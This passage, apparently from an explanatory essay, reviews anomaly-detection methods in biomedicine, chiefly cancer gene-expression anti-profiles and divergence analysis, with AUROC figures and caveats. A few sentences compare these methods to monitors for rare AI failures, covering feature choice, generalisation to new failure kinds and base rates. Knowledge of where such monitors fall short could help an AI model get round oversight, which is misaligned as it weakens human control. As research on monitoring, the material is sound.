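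The classifier's average AUROC was 0.69, and its balanced accuracy was 65 percent, where guessing would give 50. If the scores followed the Gaussian pattern used earlier, it would catch about 17 percent of patients at a false positive rate of 5 percent. When Volkmer and colleagues mixed the datasets, so that the training and test data included people from the same sites, the AUROC rose to 0.76, so some of what the classifier learned was evidently specific to a site. In two of the datasets, patients were on average about ten years older than the healthy people, so an imperfect adjustment for age could have helped the classifier.

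Extreme deviations were again common in both groups, partly because Volkmer and colleagues set the threshold at only 1.96 standard deviations. About 86 percent of patients and 70 percent of healthy people had at least one negative deviation, so flagging everyone with one would give a balanced accuracy of only 58 percent. None of the 177 features was extremely low in more than 14 percent of patients. Patients with more extreme deviations tended to do worse on tests of thinking speed and coordination, but did not have more severe psychiatric symptoms.

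### Cancer anti-profiles

Tumours offer a more promising example, because researchers have found particular genes whose activity varies little in normal tissue and a lot in cancer. Corrada Bravo, Pihur and colleagues (2012), in *Gene expression anti-profiles as a basis for accurate universal cancer signatures*, used this to build a test they call an anti-profile. A traditional signature describes what a cancer looks like, whereas an anti-profile counts the ways in which a sample fails to look normal. The procedure has four steps:

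1. Measure the expression, or activity, of each gene in samples of normal tissue and known tumours.
2. Keep the genes whose standard deviation among tumours is at least twice that among normal samples.
3. Give each of these genes a normal range, which extends five median absolute deviations either side of the median for normal samples. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the normal samples from their own median.
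4. Count how many of these genes fall outside their normal range in a new sample, and classify the sample as cancer if the count exceeds a cut-off.

Suppose a gene's expression follows a Gaussian distribution with the same average in normal samples and tumours, but twice the standard deviation in tumours. It will fall outside the normal range in about one normal sample in 1,300 but in 9 percent of tumours. With 100 such genes, the average number outside the range is below 0.1 for normal samples and about 9 for tumours. This count can separate the two groups well, even though most tumours fall within the normal range for any single gene.

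Corrada Bravo and colleagues first built an anti-profile for colon cancer from one study and tested it on another. They considered only genes in stretches of DNA where colon cancer is known to remove chemical marks. The AUROC was 0.94, or 1.00 when they swapped the two studies. But the anti-profiles classified only 76 and 86 percent of samples correctly. Where the AUROC was 1.00, the errors must have come from the choice of cut-off.

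They then looked for genes that vary in many kinds of cancer, using thousands of samples from public databases. The resulting universal anti-profile used 100 genes that are normally active in at most three tissues. In the most demanding test, they left out all samples from one tissue, both normal and cancerous, built the anti-profile from the others and applied it to the tissue they had left out. They did this for the adrenal cortex, colon, endometrium, kidney, skin, stomach and vulva, and the AUROC exceeded 0.87 every time. Under the Gaussian pattern, an AUROC of 0.87 would mean catching about 23 percent of tumours at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

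Researchers set an anti-profile's ranges using normal tissue, but they choose its genes using known tumours. Leaving out a tissue therefore tests whether knowledge of some cancers helps to detect others, much as researchers test AI detectors on a kind of failure missing from the training data.

The method works on new tissues because the same genes become unstable across tumours, even though their expression differs from one tumour to another. A developer of an AI monitor could likewise use recorded failures to choose features that are steady in acceptable behaviour and variable in failures, then set the boundary from acceptable cases alone. This would help detect new failures only if they disturbed the same features.

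Corrada Bravo and colleagues also applied the colon anti-profile to blood samples without retraining it. Its AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.81 for an existing five-gene test, but the samples came from only 15 patients and 15 healthy people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The anti-profile might also have detected differences in the mix of white blood cells rather than the cancer itself, because 12 percent of its genes are specific to one of two types of white blood cell.

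Corrada Bravo and colleagues hope that anti-profiles will eventually lead to cheap screening tests. Such tests would face the same base-rate problem as monitors for rare AI failures. If five in every 1,000 people screened had colon cancer, a test with an AUROC of 0.89 and a false positive rate of 5 percent would catch about three of the five and wrongly flag about 50 healthy people, assuming the Gaussian pattern.

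### Benign and malignant growths

Benign growths also vary more than normal tissue, but less than cancers do. Dinalankara and Corrada Bravo (2013), in *Anomaly Classification with the Anti-Profile Support Vector Machine*, used this difference to tell the two apart. An ordinary support vector machine, a supervised method, compares a new growth with known benign and malignant ones. Theirs compares it only with normal samples:

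f(x) = d + Σ cᵢ k(zᵢ, x)

Here x is the new growth, zᵢ is a normal sample and k measures how similar they are. The labelled growths determine the constant d and the weights cᵢ, so the method is still supervised, but it compares every growth with the same set of normal samples. A classifier built on consistent normal samples is meant to change less when researchers replace a few of the highly varied growths in the training set.

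In simulations where the two kinds of growth differed only in their spread, this method was more accurate than an ordinary support vector machine. The two were about equally accurate on real colon samples (25 normal, 19 benign and 16 malignant), and both were almost perfect on adrenal samples. On the real data, this method's boundary depended on far fewer of the labelled growths, which Dinalankara and Corrada Bravo take as a sign of stability. The accuracy figures are probably too high for both methods, because the researchers chose the best setting for each by looking at the test results.

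In their later paper, *Gene Expression Signatures Based on Variability can Robustly Predict Tumor Progression*, Dinalankara and Corrada Bravo (2015) extend the approach to patients' outcomes. They report that deviations from normal expression can predict relapse and survival, and can also separate benign from malignant growths. They were responding to a wider problem in cancer research, where many gene signatures do well at first but fail on new patients.

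### A baseline from normal tissue alone

A more recent method, divergence analysis, does not need tumours to choose the genes. It converts each sample's gene measurements to ranks, finds each gene's normal range and marks the gene as low, normal or high. In *An R package for divergence analysis of omics data*, Dinalankara, Ke and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it on 114 normal breast samples and 1,097 breast tumours, using all 20,530 genes in the data.

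Dinalankara and colleagues chose the ranges so that at most 1 percent of genes would be abnormal in the average normal sample. The actual figure was 0.7 percent, or about 140 genes. New normal samples would probably have more, because the software calculates this share from the same samples it uses to set the ranges. They did not test how well the number of abnormal genes separates tumours from normal tissue, so the results don't show whether the method can match an anti-profile without using known tumours.

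The demonstration shows that tumours of the same type can depart from normal in the same way. The gene for the oestrogen receptor, a protein that responds to the hormone oestrogen, was outside its normal range in 70 percent of tumours that lack the receptor but in only 2 percent of those that have it. A supervised detector could learn this pattern, but a count of abnormal genes treats it like any other departure.

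The count also depends on which cells are in the sample. Among the tumours, it correlated at only 0.17 with the percentage of tumour cells pathologists recorded, but at 0.78 with a genetic estimate of how common one type of immune cell was. Two samples from the same tumour could therefore have different counts because one contained more immune cells.
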